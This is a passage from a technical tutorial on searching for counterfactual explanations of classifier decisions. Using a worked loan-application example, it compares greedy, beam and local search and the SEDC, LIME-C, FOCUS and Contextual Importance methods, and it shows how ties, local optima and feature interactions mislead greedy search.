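4. Count the changes made so far as k, and record as H(k) the new output or H(k − 1), whichever is higher.
5. Go back to step 2 until k reaches a chosen limit or no features remain.

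For the minimum output curve she starts again from x, replaces "highest" with "lowest" and "higher" with "lower", and records the results as L(k).

With one candidate value per feature, the first round takes n queries, the second n − 1, and so on. A run of s rounds takes

n + (n − 1) + … + (n − s + 1) = sn − s(s − 1)/2

queries, besides the one for the instance. For 34 features and six changes that is 189. The downward run can reuse the first 34 results, so the two runs together take 344. With five candidate values per feature, a single run takes 945 queries, while there are about 21 billion versions with exactly six changes. On small problems the saving disappears. Two complete greedy runs on the loan example can take 26 queries, and the analyst might as well make all 32.

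Every output that a greedy run records belongs to a version of the instance that she has actually queried. It follows that

m(k) ≤ L(k) ≤ H(k) ≤ M(k),

so the greedy curves bound the true ones only from the inside. If H crosses the threshold at k = 6, the analyst has a counterfactual with six changes, and the smallest one has six or fewer. If H never crosses, she has not shown that the applicant's case is hopeless. In the loan example H(2) is 0.40 while M(2) is 0.80, because the search has committed itself to C in the first round. A bound from the outside would need a guarantee about versions that she has not queried.

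She can tighten the inside bounds without extra queries by keeping every result from both runs. The upward run queries many versions with low outputs, and any of those outputs may be below L(k).

The greedy curves are exact if the output is additive. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proved a closely related result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Suppose removing the k words with the largest contributions changes the class, but removing the top k − 1 does not. Any other k − 1 words contribute no more in total than the top k − 1, so removing them cannot change the class either. Removing words in order of contribution, largest first, therefore finds a smallest set whose removal changes the class. The proof also covers logistic regression, because converting log-odds into probabilities preserves their order.

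The time-series paper uses a variant of this loop that copies in another instance's values one at a time, always picking the one that raises the predicted probability most, and stops when the probability reaches a chosen threshold. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) runs the loop up to a fixed number of features and suggests giving higher importance to those picked earlier. That ordering can mislead under an AND rule, because the output changes only when the second feature is added, so that feature appears responsible for the whole change.

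Each round takes much more computation in Goyal and colleagues' version. They divide the network's internal representation of each photograph into a grid of cells, and any cell of the second photograph may replace any cell of the first. A 16 by 16 grid gives 65,536 possible replacements to test in the first round. To reduce the computation, they can instead choose each replacement by gradient descent, which reached the same solution as the exhaustive rounds for about 80% of the bird photographs. This requires access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only submit queries can't use it.

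### Searching over words and over bins

Martens and Provost wanted to explain why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content. Their algorithm, SEDC, starts by removing each word on its own and recording the new score. If a removal changes the class, SEDC saves it as an explanation. It then takes the set of removed words that has moved the score furthest towards the other class, tries removing each remaining word as well, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds.

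Unlike the greedy search above, SEDC keeps all the unsuccessful combinations on a list and always extends the best of them, so it can abandon a set of words and return to an earlier one. It also skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. The scores don't have to be probabilities, as long as a higher score means stronger evidence for the class.

The case study used 25,706 web pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. By removing at most 30 words, SEDC explained 84% of the test pages for a linear classifier and 82% for a nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took an average of 3 seconds for the linear classifier and 169 seconds for the nonlinear one. Martens and Provost attributed the difference to the nonlinear classifier taking far longer to score each page, rather than to extra backtracking in the search. Running time can therefore be hard to estimate from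 the number of queries alone.

They also drew a chart, "Score Evolution", that is close to a minimum output curve. It plots the scores of three pages against the number of words removed, and the class changes where a line falls below zero. One page needs about 40 removals because many words each provide weak evidence. Another needs about 15 because it starts from a very high score. A user with a ten-word limit gets no explanation for either page, but the chart shows how far each one is from the threshold after ten removals. Each line follows the words of one explanation, so it matches the true minimum curve only if those words are the best choice for every number of removals.

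Ramon and colleagues applied SEDC to any data in which most features are zero, such as the films a person has watched or the pages they have liked. Across 13 datasets, the median time per explanation was under a second, but some explanations took up to 212 seconds, mostly those that needed many changes. They stopped each search at the first explanation, which saves time but can miss a smaller one when the classifier is nonlinear. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the method to images by removing segments instead of words.

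A feature such as income can change by different amounts, unlike a word, which is either present or absent. ViCE, by Gomez and colleagues, divides the values of such features into bins and, in each round, moves one unlocked feature to the bin directly above or below. It tests both directions for every unlocked feature and makes the move that brings the output closest to the other class. A round therefore takes at most two queries per feature, however many bins there are. By default, ViCE changes at most five features, by at most five bins each.

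Several rounds may move the same feature, so an analyst who wants H(k) from such a search must count the changed features, not the rounds. The tool found no counterfactual for the homeowner within its default limits of five features and five bins, but one may exist beyond them. Gomez and colleagues concluded that the classifier gives great weight to features that depend on time, but the failed search alone is weak evidence for that.

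In *AdViCE*, Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) extended the search to categorical features, which have no "next" bin, by letting it switch between categories. They knew of more sophisticated methods but kept the greedy search because it is fast, easy to implement and works with any classifier, and because users can easily add their own constraints. These are good reasons for an interactive tool, but both papers describe a counterfactual as the minimal set of changes, and a greedy search cannot guarantee finding that set for a nonlinear classifier.

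### The output range at each value of one feature

M and m show what is possible with k changes but not what any particular feature has to do with it. A second kind of curve answers that question. The analyst picks a feature j, sets it to a value v, and looks for the highest and lowest outputs when up to r other features may change as well:

Uⱼ(v) = max f(x′) and Lⱼ(v) = min f(x′), over all versions x′ with x′ⱼ = v and at most r other changed features.

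With r = 0 both are equal to the ICE curve gⱼ(v). With a larger r they form a band around it, and the ICE curve always stays inside because the other features are free to keep their values. For three features of the loan example and one other change, the bands are:

| Feature | Its own curve | Range if not changed | Range if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.30 (flat) | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
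| C | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| E | 0.30 to 0.30 (flat) | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

Single-feature analysis does not distinguish proof of income (A) from a new phone number (E), because both have a flat curve at 0.30. The bands do, because one further change can raise the output to 0.80 once the applicant has proved her income, whereas a new phone number leaves the range unchanged.

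For longer employment (C), the whole band moves up by 0.10 and keeps its width. A feature that only adds its own effect to that of the others shifts the band without changing its width, so a band whose width varies is a sign of interaction. But a constant width does not rule out interaction. Under the XOR rule with two boxes on a form, the boxes interact strongly, yet the range is 0.30 to 0.80 whether or not the applicant ticks the first box.

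For yes/no features and r = 1, the queries from the all-pairs test are enough to compute the bands for all features. For larger r, the analyst can run a greedy search upward and downward at each value of the chosen feature, and this band again lies inside the true one. On a plot for a numerical feature, the analyst can see where the upper edge of the band crosses the threshold, and so which values leave the applicant a chance if the applicant also changes something else.

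### Contextual Importance for sets of features

Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, uses lowest and highest outputs to measure how much a feature, or a set of features, matters for one instance. Let Cmin(S) and Cmax(S) be the lowest and highest outputs when only the features in the set S may vary. The Contextual Importance of S is the width of this range as a share of the widest range the output could have:

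CI(S) = [Cmax(S) − Cmin(S)] / (absmax − absmin).

For a probability the denominator is 1. A companion measure, Contextual Utility, gives the position of the instance's own output within the range:

CU(S) = [f(x) − Cmin(S)] / [Cmax(S) − Cmin(S)].

In the loan example, A and B each have an importance of 0, but as a set they have an importance of 0.50. Their utility as a set is 0 because the current application has the lowest output that A and B allow. The loan size (D) has an importance of 0.10 and a utility of 1, so the applicant should not change it.

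The output curves M(k) and m(k) are the largest Cmax(S) and the smallest Cmin(S) among all sets S of k features. In Contextual Importance, the analyst names the set, which Främling calls an "intermediate concept", instead of searching over sets. This works if she already knows which features belong together. An analyst who grouped proof of income with longer employment under "work", and left the guarantor on its own, would get an importance of 0.10 for "work" and 0 for the guarantor, and would miss the joint effect.

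Främling also allows dividing a feature's range by that of a larger set containing it, to explain the set through its members. For the pair A and B, this gives 0 / 0.50 = 0 for each feature, so the comparison is no better than Shapley values at showing that the applicant needs both.

An experiment with iris flowers shows the effect of joint changes in a trained classifier. Främling's neural network sorted flowers into three species by the length and width of their sepals and petals. For one flower, a typical Virginica, the predicted probability of Setosa was 0.012. Since Cmax(S) = f(x) + CI(S) × [1 − CU(S)], the published importances and utilities are enough to recover the highest output for each set:

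| Measurements that may vary | Highest probability of Setosa |
|---|---|
| Petal length | 0.32 |
| Petal length and width | 0.41 |
| All four | 0.87 |

Changing only one measurement never raises the flower's Setosa output above 0.32. Främling therefore writes that the flower is clearly not a Setosa and that modifying any of the values would not change this, which is true only if the values change one at a time. If the output were additive, the importance of all four measurements together would equal the sum of their separate importances, but the joint importance is 0.869 and the sum is 0.486. Some of these random combinations of petal and sepal measurements may not occur in nature, so the result is about the network rather than irises.

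Främling estimated the ranges from 1,000 random versions per set. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) marks the lowest and highest outputs on plots of single features and adds both ends of each feature's range to the random values. For a numerical feature, the estimate is then certain to be exact if the output only rises or only falls along the range. For a categorical feature, the method tries every category.

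Random sampling can easily miss a joint effect that occurs in a small region. In *Context-specific sampling method for contextual explanations*, Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling constructed a case in which the output peaks only when one feature is between 2,990 and 3,005 and another is above 13. When they drew values evenly from the whole range, they needed 250 samples to detect the peak. A sampler that followed the distribution of the training data detected it with 50. The test favours their sampler, because they placed a third of the training data almost exactly at 3,000 on the first feature. Following the training data would make a search less likely to find a joint change that is rare in that data.

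## How local optima and ties mislead greedy search

In the loan example, greedy search makes a first choice from which it cannot recover. The best single change is longer employment (C), which raises the output to 0.40. The search takes it and then tries adding each of the other four changes:

| Changes | Output |
|---|---|
| C and A | 0.40 |
| C and B | 0.40 |
| C and D | 0.30 |
| C and E | 0.40 |

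None of these outputs is above 0.40, so a search that accepts only improvements stops after ten queries, below the 0.50 threshold. But the applicant could reach 0.80 with proof of income (A) and a guarantor (B), or 0.90 if she also kept C.

The application with only C changed is a local optimum: no single further change improves it, although a joint change would. Changing A, B or E next results in a tie because all three changes give the same output, so a search that continues must pick one without any information about which is best.

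### Why the search gets stuck

Write S for the set of changes made so far and f(S) for the resulting output. The search is stuck at S if

f(S ∪ {j}) ≤ f(S) for every remaining change j, but f(S ∪ T) > f(S) for some set T of two or more remaining changes.

Changing any one feature alone does not help, but changing all the features in a set T together does. This can happen only if features interact. In an additive classifier, the effect of changing T would be the sum of the effects of changing each of its members, and a sum of zero or negative numbers cannot be positive.

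A local optimum is harder to escape when single steps lower the output than when they leave it unchanged. In the loan example, A and B are flat steps, so a search that accepts steps without gain can get past the local optimum. Now suppose the classifier subtracted 0.05 for either document alone but still gave 0.80 for both together. After C, adding A or B would lower the output from 0.40 to 0.35, and the new phone number (E) would be the only change that doesn't lower it. A search that accepts flat steps but no losses would add E and stop at 0.40. Only a search that also accepts losses would go on to add A and B.

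### Explanations with too many changes

A greedy search can also reach the threshold but return an explanation that includes unnecessary changes. If it accepts flat steps in the loan example, it may change C, then A, then B, and finish at 0.90. The applicant doesn't need C, because A and B alone give 0.80. Pruning, which undoes such changes, would remove C and leave the smallest counterfactual.

Pruning does not always help. If three independent changes that each add 0.08 replace C, the search takes them one after another, the output rises to 0.38, 0.46 and 0.54, and the application succeeds. Leaving out any one of the three would return the output to 0.46, so the set is subset-minimal and pruning removes nothing. Yet A and B alone would have been enough. The search never stalled or met a tie between useful and useless changes, so steady progress does not show that an explanation is the smallest.

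### When greedy search is safe

Greedy search finds a smallest counterfactual if the output is additive and the analyst fixes each feature's candidate values in advance. Martens and Provost argued this for the case of removing words, and their argument also covers logistic regression.

Greedy search can stall even with an additive classifier if one change forces another, as when a longer account history makes the applicant older, because the search no longer chooses among separate changes. Moving a feature in small steps can also cause a stall. ViCE, the tool by Gomez and colleagues, tries only the bins directly above and below a feature's current one. If raising income by one bin lowers the output slightly but raising it by two increases the output a lot, such a search can miss the gain even when features don't interact. A search that queries every candidate value would find it.

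Some interactions are harmless too. Greedy search has a guarantee when changes bring diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from a change never grows as the analyst adds others:

f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {j}) − f(T), whenever T contains all of S and j is not in T.

Mathematicians call such a function submodular. A function is submodular exactly when the pairwise interaction is zero or negative from every starting point. If no change lowers the output either, a classical theorem guarantees that k greedy steps achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with k changes.

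An AND rule breaks this condition because its returns increase, with a pairwise interaction of +0.50 between A and B. In the loan example, two greedy steps raise the output by 0.10, only 20% of the 0.50 gain possible with two changes.

With an OR rule, greedy search can give a reliable curve for the maximum output but a misleading one for the minimum. The lender from before approves anyone with a guarantor or a house. An applicant with neither gains 0.50 from whichever she adds first and nothing from the second, so returns diminish and greedy search works. To find the lowest output for an applicant with both, an analyst has to remove both, because removing only one has no effect.

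An analyst explaining a single prediction cannot assume diminishing returns. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, score a set of features by the probability that the decision changes when those features take random values and the others stay fixed. They prove that returns diminish when this score is an average over all inputs, but not always when it describes one input. The loan example is a counterexample because, if yes and no are equally likely, the score is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for the pair.

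Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reach a similar conclusion about methods that explain image classifiers by adding regions of the image greedily. Many of these methods score a set of regions X by

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X),

where G is the model's response to the regions shown and U is the whole image. The score is high if X is enough to produce the response and the response disappears without X. Gu and colleagues prove that F cannot have diminishing returns unless it is additive. The reason is that F(X) and F(U∖X) always add up to 2G(U), so if returns diminished they would also have to increase, and only additive functions satisfy both conditions. Greedy search nevertheless performs well in their experiments. Without the guarantee a search may still succeed, but the analyst has to judge it by its results.

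### SEDC compared with LIME-C and SHAP-C

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison on real data in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2019 study. They tested SEDC, which removes words or other features and always extends the most promising set, against two methods of their own.

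LIME-C makes 5,000 copies of the instance, removes a random selection of features from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It fits LIME's linear model to the outputs and ranks the features by their coefficients. Then it removes the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on until the decision changes. SHAP-C does the same with SHAP's weights, but draws its 5,000 samples from the smallest and largest subsets first. All three methods had limits of 30 removed features and five minutes, and SEDC also had a limit of 50 rounds.

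Ten of the 13 datasets recorded behaviour, such as films watched or pages liked, and three contained text. The number of features ranged from 1,682 to 190,991, but the average instance had only between 2 and 229 of them. For each dataset Ramon and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier. These were logistic regression and a neural network for behaviour, and two kinds of support vector machine for text. They then tried to explain up to 300 positive predictions of each classifier. The table gives the share for which each method found a counterfactual:

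| Classifier and data | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of 13 datasets | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear, average of 13 datasets | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Nonlinear, Facebook likes | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Nonlinear, dating site | 77.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Nonlinear, larger film dataset | 89.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Nonlinear, fraud | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, Flickr | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

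SEDC did best on the linear classifiers, for which it provably finds the smallest explanation. On the nonlinear ones, it explained significantly fewer instances than at least one rival in 5 of the 13 datasets. Flickr lowers all three nonlinear averages for the percentage of instances explained. Without it, they are 93.7%, 98.0% and 95.8%. Flickr instances have only about three features each, so SEDC can try nearly every combination in 50 rounds. Most of the unexplained Flickr instances therefore probably have no set of removals that changes the decision.

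For linear classifiers, SEDC's explanations had a median size of between 1 and 3 features, and the other methods matched it on every dataset but one. For nonlinear classifiers, no method was consistently better. On the dating site, the median was 2.5 features for SEDC, 3 for each of the other methods, and 22 for a baseline that removed features at random. On the Facebook data, SEDC's median was 4.5, slightly higher than the other methods', and a quarter of its explanations had more than 13 features. These figures favour SEDC because they cover only instances that every method could explain, which excludes SEDC's failures.

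SEDC also had the lowest or joint lowest median time in 25 of the 26 combinations of dataset and classifier. The exception was the nonlinear classifier for the dating site, where SEDC took 0.84 seconds and LIME-C took 0.71. The medians for LIME-C and SHAP-C ranged up to about 3 seconds, but their times hardly depended on the size of the explanation. In the preprint, Ramon and colleagues report that neither method ever took more than 9 seconds, whereas SEDC sometimes took far longer. The difference is larger when measured in queries. LIME-C uses about 5,000 for any instance, while SEDC needs fewer than 700 to remove three features from a dating-site user with 227.

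SEDC's failures on nonlinear classifiers came from ties. For some instances, removing any one feature left the score unchanged, so SEDC had to pick one arbitrarily, sometimes in several rounds in a row. After enough bad picks, it reached the limit of 50 rounds. As a rough illustration, suppose a user has 227 features and the score changes only when two particular ones are both removed. A search that picks at random would make 75 useless picks on average before choosing either of them.

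LIME-C handles this better because it removes many features at once and so measures their joint effects. In the loan example, with changes in place of removals, if LIME-C sampled all 32 versions equally often, its coefficients would be 0.25 for A and for B, 0.10 for C, −0.10 for D and 0 for E. It would try the top feature, then the top two, which are the best explanation. But a ranking by average effect becomes less useful as rules get longer. If the extra 0.50 required four changes instead of two, each of the four would have a coefficient of 0.0625. C would then rank first, and LIME-C would return five changes where four are enough.

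Sampling can also miss the effect altogether. For the fraud cases that SHAP-C failed to explain, every coefficient was zero, so the search had no ranking to follow. With 7,000 samples instead of 5,000, the share of cases explained rose to as much as 100%.

A low success rate can have causes other than ties. Brughmans and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, ran SEDC on ten tabular datasets, replacing each value with the feature's mean or most common value. It explained only 69.0% of predictions by random forests and 76.3% of those by neural networks, but on each dataset it explained every prediction of one of the two classes. If replacing every value leaves the predicted class unchanged, a search can make all the replacements without finding a counterfactual, a problem that different replacement values can fix but better tie-breaking cannot.

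### Where ties come from

Many ties come from the way a classifier computes its output. In a random forest that counts votes, each of T trees votes for or against approval. The output is the share of votes in favour, so it can take only the T + 1 values 0, 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1. A change that brings an applicant closer to approval in many trees but does not flip any vote leaves the output unchanged.

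Other forests average the probabilities stored in the trees' leaves, the end points of their branches. This gives more distinct values, but the output is still piecewise constant, changing only when a feature crosses a threshold where a tree splits. If a tree splits on income at £35,000, it treats £31,000 and £34,000 alike. Brughmans and Martens also tested CFproto, a method that looks for a direction of improvement by making small changes to the input. It found counterfactuals for 97.2% of predictions by neural networks but only 73.5% of those by random forests. They suspect that small changes often don't change a forest's output.

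Trees also produce AND rules easily. Suppose a tree's first split tests for a guarantor, and a second split tests for proof of income, but only on the branch for applicants with a guarantor. An applicant without a guarantor never reaches the second split, so proof of income has no effect on this tree's output for her.

In other cases the changes produce different classifier outputs, but the analyst cannot see the difference. If a query returns only the decision, every refusal ties with every other, even when the underlying output is additive. Rounding has a milder effect, since a system that reports whole percentages hides only gains too small to change the rounded figure.

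Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are particularly prone to this. Even without deliberate rounding, single-precision arithmetic, which many neural networks use, makes a probability exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 17. Gomez and colleagues found that ViCE mostly returned counterfactuals for predictions near 50% and seldom for very high or low ones. They attribute this to the larger changes that extreme predictions require. If a tool also uses rounded probabilities, ties would make these cases even harder.

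### How the choice between tied changes affects the explanation

After C, the loan search has a tie between A, B and E at 0.40. What it returns depends on its rule for ties:

| Rule for ties | Changes in order | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if nothing improves | C | No counterfactual |
| First column, order A, B, C, D, E | C, A, B | 3 |
| First column, order E, D, C, B, A | C, E, B, A | 4 |
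| Random, probability 2/3 | C, then A and B in either order | 3 |
| Random, probability 1/3 | C, E, then A and B in either order | 4 |

The best answer, A and B alone, is missing from the table because every one of these searches begins with C.

Many programs break ties by column order, often without the analyst noticing, because a function that finds the highest value usually returns the first one it meets. Ramon and colleagues describe SEDC's choice among tied features as random, but they also note that SEDC follows the same path every time it runs, so the order in which the features are stored presumably determines the choice. In the loan example, 40 of the 120 possible column orders place E before both A and B and lead to four changes. The explanation given to the applicant would then include a new phone number only because of that feature's position in the table.

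Column order can even change the main advice. Suppose a deposit and a second signature would together also add 0.50. After C, these two changes tie with A, B and E. If the deposit comes first in the table, the search then adds the second signature, and the explanation includes neither proof of income nor a guarantor. Two applicants with identical files could get different advice because someone rearranged the columns between their applications. Both explanations would be correct, so checking that each one changes the decision would not reveal the problem.

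The number of useless changes grows with the number of irrelevant features. If m irrelevant features tie with A and B, a search that breaks ties at random changes m/3 of them on average before it picks A or B. With thirty features, of which only A, B and C have any effect, the search makes 9 useless changes on average, and the average explanation has 12 changes instead of 2.

Label-only access shows that ties and local optima are separate problems. If the analyst sees only decisions, all five single changes tie in the first round. Two of the five are A and B, and if she picks either, the next round reveals the other. Choosing at random, she therefore finds the best explanation 40% of the time and needs three changes on average. An analyst who sees the outputs always picks C first, so she never finds the best explanation and needs 3⅓ changes on average. In most problems the outputs are still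 useful because they also point to features that do help.

### Signs of trouble

A flat stretch followed by a jump in the greedy curve suggests that an earlier change became useful only when combined with a later one. In the loan example, with the columns in alphabetical order, the highest outputs found after 0, 1, 2 and 3 changes are 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90. A flat stretch at the end is harder to interpret, because the search may have run out of useful changes or stopped before reaching a jump.

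Another sign is that the result varies with the random seed or the column order. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, criticise heuristic counterfactual searches in general for being sensitive to their starting conditions. An easy test is to reverse the column order and run the search again. In the loan example, the second run adds E to the explanation, but E cannot be necessary because the first run succeeded without it. The analyst can also record how many changes tied for the best output in each round. If most of them did, the search's choices were largely arbitrary.

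The test doesn't work in reverse. Both column orders start with C, and a set that every run contains may still include unnecessary changes.

### Breaking ties with more information

If the tie exists only in the reported number, the analyst should ask for a more precise output. Log-odds separate probabilities near 0 or 1, unless the system has already rounded those probabilities. An average of leaf probabilities distinguishes more cases than a count of votes, and a score distinguishes far more than a decision. None of this helps in the loan example, because A, B and E all give exactly 0.40 after C and so have the same log-odds, −0.41.

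A separate rule for ties, such as preferring the change that keeps the result closest to the instance, makes the choice reproducible and independent of column order. Including distance in the main score isn't enough. One version of NICE, the algorithm by Brughmans and Martens, picks the change with the largest gain per unit of distance, but if every gain is zero, so is every ratio. Preferring the smaller change among equals settles the tie, though not necessarily well. The new phone number is probably the easiest of the three changes for the applicant, so the search would add it first and end up with four changes.

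Ramon and colleagues suggest running LIME first and having SEDC try features in the order LIME ranks them. This would be a better rule for the loan example, because LIME ranks A and B ahead of E.

The analyst can also keep all the tied candidates. After C, she would continue from C with A, C with B and C with E. The next round has six different versions to query instead of three, and one of them is A, B and C with an output of 0.90, so she now gets three changes whatever the column order. She still doesn't find the pair A and B, because A and B each alone had a lower output than C in the first round. To keep them, she would need a wider search that also retains candidates with lower outputs. The number of queries also grows quickly when she keeps every tie. If 100 changes tie, the next round has 4,950 pairs, and if those tie as well, the round after that has 161,700 sets of three.

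### Smoothing the trees

For tree-based classifiers, Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, remove the flat stretches themselves. A tree normally sends an input entirely to one side of a split, depending on whether feature x is above the threshold θ. FOCUS replaces this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that assigns the input partly to each side. The weight of the upper side is

1 / (1 + e^(−σ(x − θ))),

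where σ sets how steep the curve is. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its branch, and the tree's output is the weighted sum over its leaves. FOCUS also replaces the final choice of the class with the most votes by a softmax, a smooth function that turns the vote totals into probabilities. It then follows the slope of the smoothed output towards the other class, with a penalty for distance from the instance. The original classifier decides whether the decision has really changed.

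The loan formula shows what smoothing can do. Treat each yes/no feature as a split at 0.5, and replace A, B, C and D in the formula with their sigmoids. The outputs become:

| Changes | Original | Smoothed, σ = 4 | Smoothed, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| A or B | 0.30 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.688 | 0.567 |

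At σ = 4, A and B rank above E, which breaks the tie, but C still ranks first. At σ = 2, A and B also rank above C, and a greedy search on the smoothed outputs finds the best explanation in two steps. But stronger smoothing makes the copy less accurate. At σ = 1, the smoothed output for A and B together is 0.494, just below the threshold. Even strong smoothing gives little guidance with a long rule. If ten changes had to occur together, making the first would raise the output by less than two millionths at σ = 2.

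Lucic and colleagues tested FOCUS in 42 settings, using single trees, random forests and boosted trees on four datasets. FOCUS found a counterfactual for every instance in every setting, but they tuned σ and the other parameters partly to achieve this, which makes the result less impressive. In 36 of the settings, they also compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking, which changes the input until one tree switches its prediction and can fail when the rest of the ensemble outvotes that tree. FOCUS's counterfactuals were significantly closer on average in 20 of these settings and significantly more distant in 8.

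The smoothed copies agreed with the original classifiers on at least 70% of instances. This is acceptable for guiding a search, since the result is checked with the original classifier. But FOCUS tends to change many features slightly, so it may not suit someone who wants to change only a few. The experiments also left out categorical features. The method needs the trees' thresholds and leaf values, which a query does not return.

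*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) applies the same idea to images. It smooths the gradient that guides the search, after finding that other methods get stuck on plateaus or in local minima.

*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) lists smoothing among the heuristics for tree ensembles that may find no counterfactual even when one exists. When smoothing does find one, it may not be the smallest. An analyst with access to the trees can now use exact solvers instead. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several and finds that MaxSAT, which translates the problem into logical conditions, works particularly well for forests that count votes, where ties are most common.

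### True plateaus

On a true plateau, every individual change gives the same output however precisely the analyst measures it, so log-odds and extra decimal places cannot break the tie. In the loan example, A, B and E form a plateau. A distance rule chooses consistently but doesn't account for which changes will matter later. Random tie-breaking over several runs may find a shorter explanation. Five runs on the loan example have a 99.6% chance of producing one with three changes, but no chance of producing the pair A and B. Keeping every tied candidate works on a small plateau but amounts to a complete search on a large one.

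To find the effect by queries alone, the analyst has to query a version with both changes. *sHAIL-Causal* (Fokoué, 2026) describes a similar obstacle in the search for a variable's causal predictors. Testing small groups of variables jointly, with a stricter rule for accepting further variables, improved the results there, while restarts and backtracking with single-variable moves did not.

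## Searching for changes that work only in combination

Searches that improve on greedy search can reach an application with both proof of income (A) and a guarantor (B) by taking larger steps, keeping or combining more partial solutions, or starting with many changes at once. None of them guarantees finding the smallest counterfactual, because that requires an exact solver.

### Looking two changes ahead

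The all-pairs test, used earlier as a warning sign, also works as a search step. In each round, the analyst queries every single change and every pair of changes from the current version, then makes the single change or pair with the largest gain per change. In the loan example, longer employment (C) raises the output by 0.10, while A and B together raise it by 0.50, or 0.25 per change. Testing the ten pairs takes ten extra queries, and the search finds the smallest counterfactual in its first round. The next round adds C and reaches 0.90. If the analyst has recorded every result, she has the whole maximum output curve.

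She could instead test pairs only when greedy search stalls, which saves queries if it never stalls. In the loan example, she queries the five single changes, then C with each of the other four changes, and then C with each of the six pairs of those changes. Adding A and B to C raises the output to 0.90. This takes 15 queries, as many as before, but the explanation now includes C, a change the applicant doesn't need to make.

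Thirty features form 435 pairs, so with five candidate values per feature, the first round has 25 × 435 = 10,875 pairs of changes to test. Like the warning test, the search misses a rule that needs three changes at once. Testing sets of three as well would add only ten queries in the loan example, but 4,060 for thirty yes/no features and 507,500 for thirty features with five candidate values each.

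### Keeping several partial solutions

Beam search avoids committing to one first choice. The analyst picks a beam width w and follows these steps:

1. Query every single change and keep the w versions with the highest outputs.
2. Extend each of them by every remaining change, and query the results without repeating any.
3. Keep the w best results and return to step 2, until one crosses the threshold or the number of changes reaches a limit.

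A search with a width of 1 is greedy search. With width w, each round takes at most w × n queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the width, not the number of possible pairs.

In the loan example, a beam of width 2 keeps C and one of the three changes tied at 0.30. If it keeps A or B, the second round finds the pair. If it keeps the new phone number (E), the search needs a third round and returns A, B and C. A beam of width 3 always keeps at least one of A and B, so it always finds the pair. Its second round takes nine queries, compared with ten for testing every pair.

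The beam becomes less reliable as irrelevant features multiply. Suppose there are thirty features and only A, B and C have any effect. A beam of width 10 keeps C and nine of the 29 changes that tie. The chance that A or B is among them is

1 − (20 × 19) / (29 × 28) ≈ 0.53.

The second round then uses 245 queries and has a 53% chance of finding the pair, while testing all 435 pairs would be certain to find it. A beam can also fill up with variations on one local optimum. Here, many of the best versions in the second round combine C with one irrelevant change.

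In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) used beam search to rank the words of film reviews by their importance to a sentiment classifier. A ranking scores well if the classifier's output falls quickly when the top words are removed and recovers quickly when only the top words remain. The sentences averaged 19 words.

| Method | Score | Seconds per explanation |
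|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| Beam search, width 1 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.720 | 4.37 |

Greedy search, with a beam width of 1, already gives most of the advantage over LIME. Widening the beam to 100 adds only 0.023, and Zhou and Shah found little improvement beyond a width of 10. Serious local optima were apparently rare for greedy search in these sentences. The score also depends on the output after every removal, so it favours rankings that are good at each length over the best set of one particular size.

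A higher score did not always mean a more accurate explanation. In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence that determined the correct label, then retrained the classifier. When both classes had such a sentence, beam search placed 67% of the inserted words at the top of its ranking and LIME placed 72%. When only one class had one, beam search placed 92% and LIME 84%.

### Many short searches from random starting points

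Local search can replace a change it made earlier, whereas greedy and beam searches only add changes. Parallel Local Search, which Hase, Xie and Bansal describe in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, runs ten local searches side by side. Each run starts from a random set of features of a fixed size. At each step, it draws a similar set that it has not tried before, such as one with a single feature swapped, and moves there only if the score improves. The method returns the best set from all ten runs. Hase, Xie and Bansal usually allow 1,000 passes through the classifier in total, or about 100 per run.

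In the loan example, each run holds two changes and swaps one at a time. A run that starts with C and D might swap D for A and then C for B, which gives the best pair, A and B. But a run that reaches C and E is stuck, because swapping E for A or B leaves the output at 0.40. A run that continues until no swap helps finds A and B 72% of the time, averaged over the ten possible starting pairs. With three independent runs, the chance that at least one finds them rises to 98%.

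With thirty features, of which only A, B and C matter, a single run succeeds 9% of the time, and at least one of ten runs succeeds 61% of the time. Testing every pair is better in that case. Local search is more useful for large sets, such as half the words in a paragraph, where testing every combination is impossible. Each run has a fixed set size k, so an analyst who wants the output curves has to repeat the search for each k.

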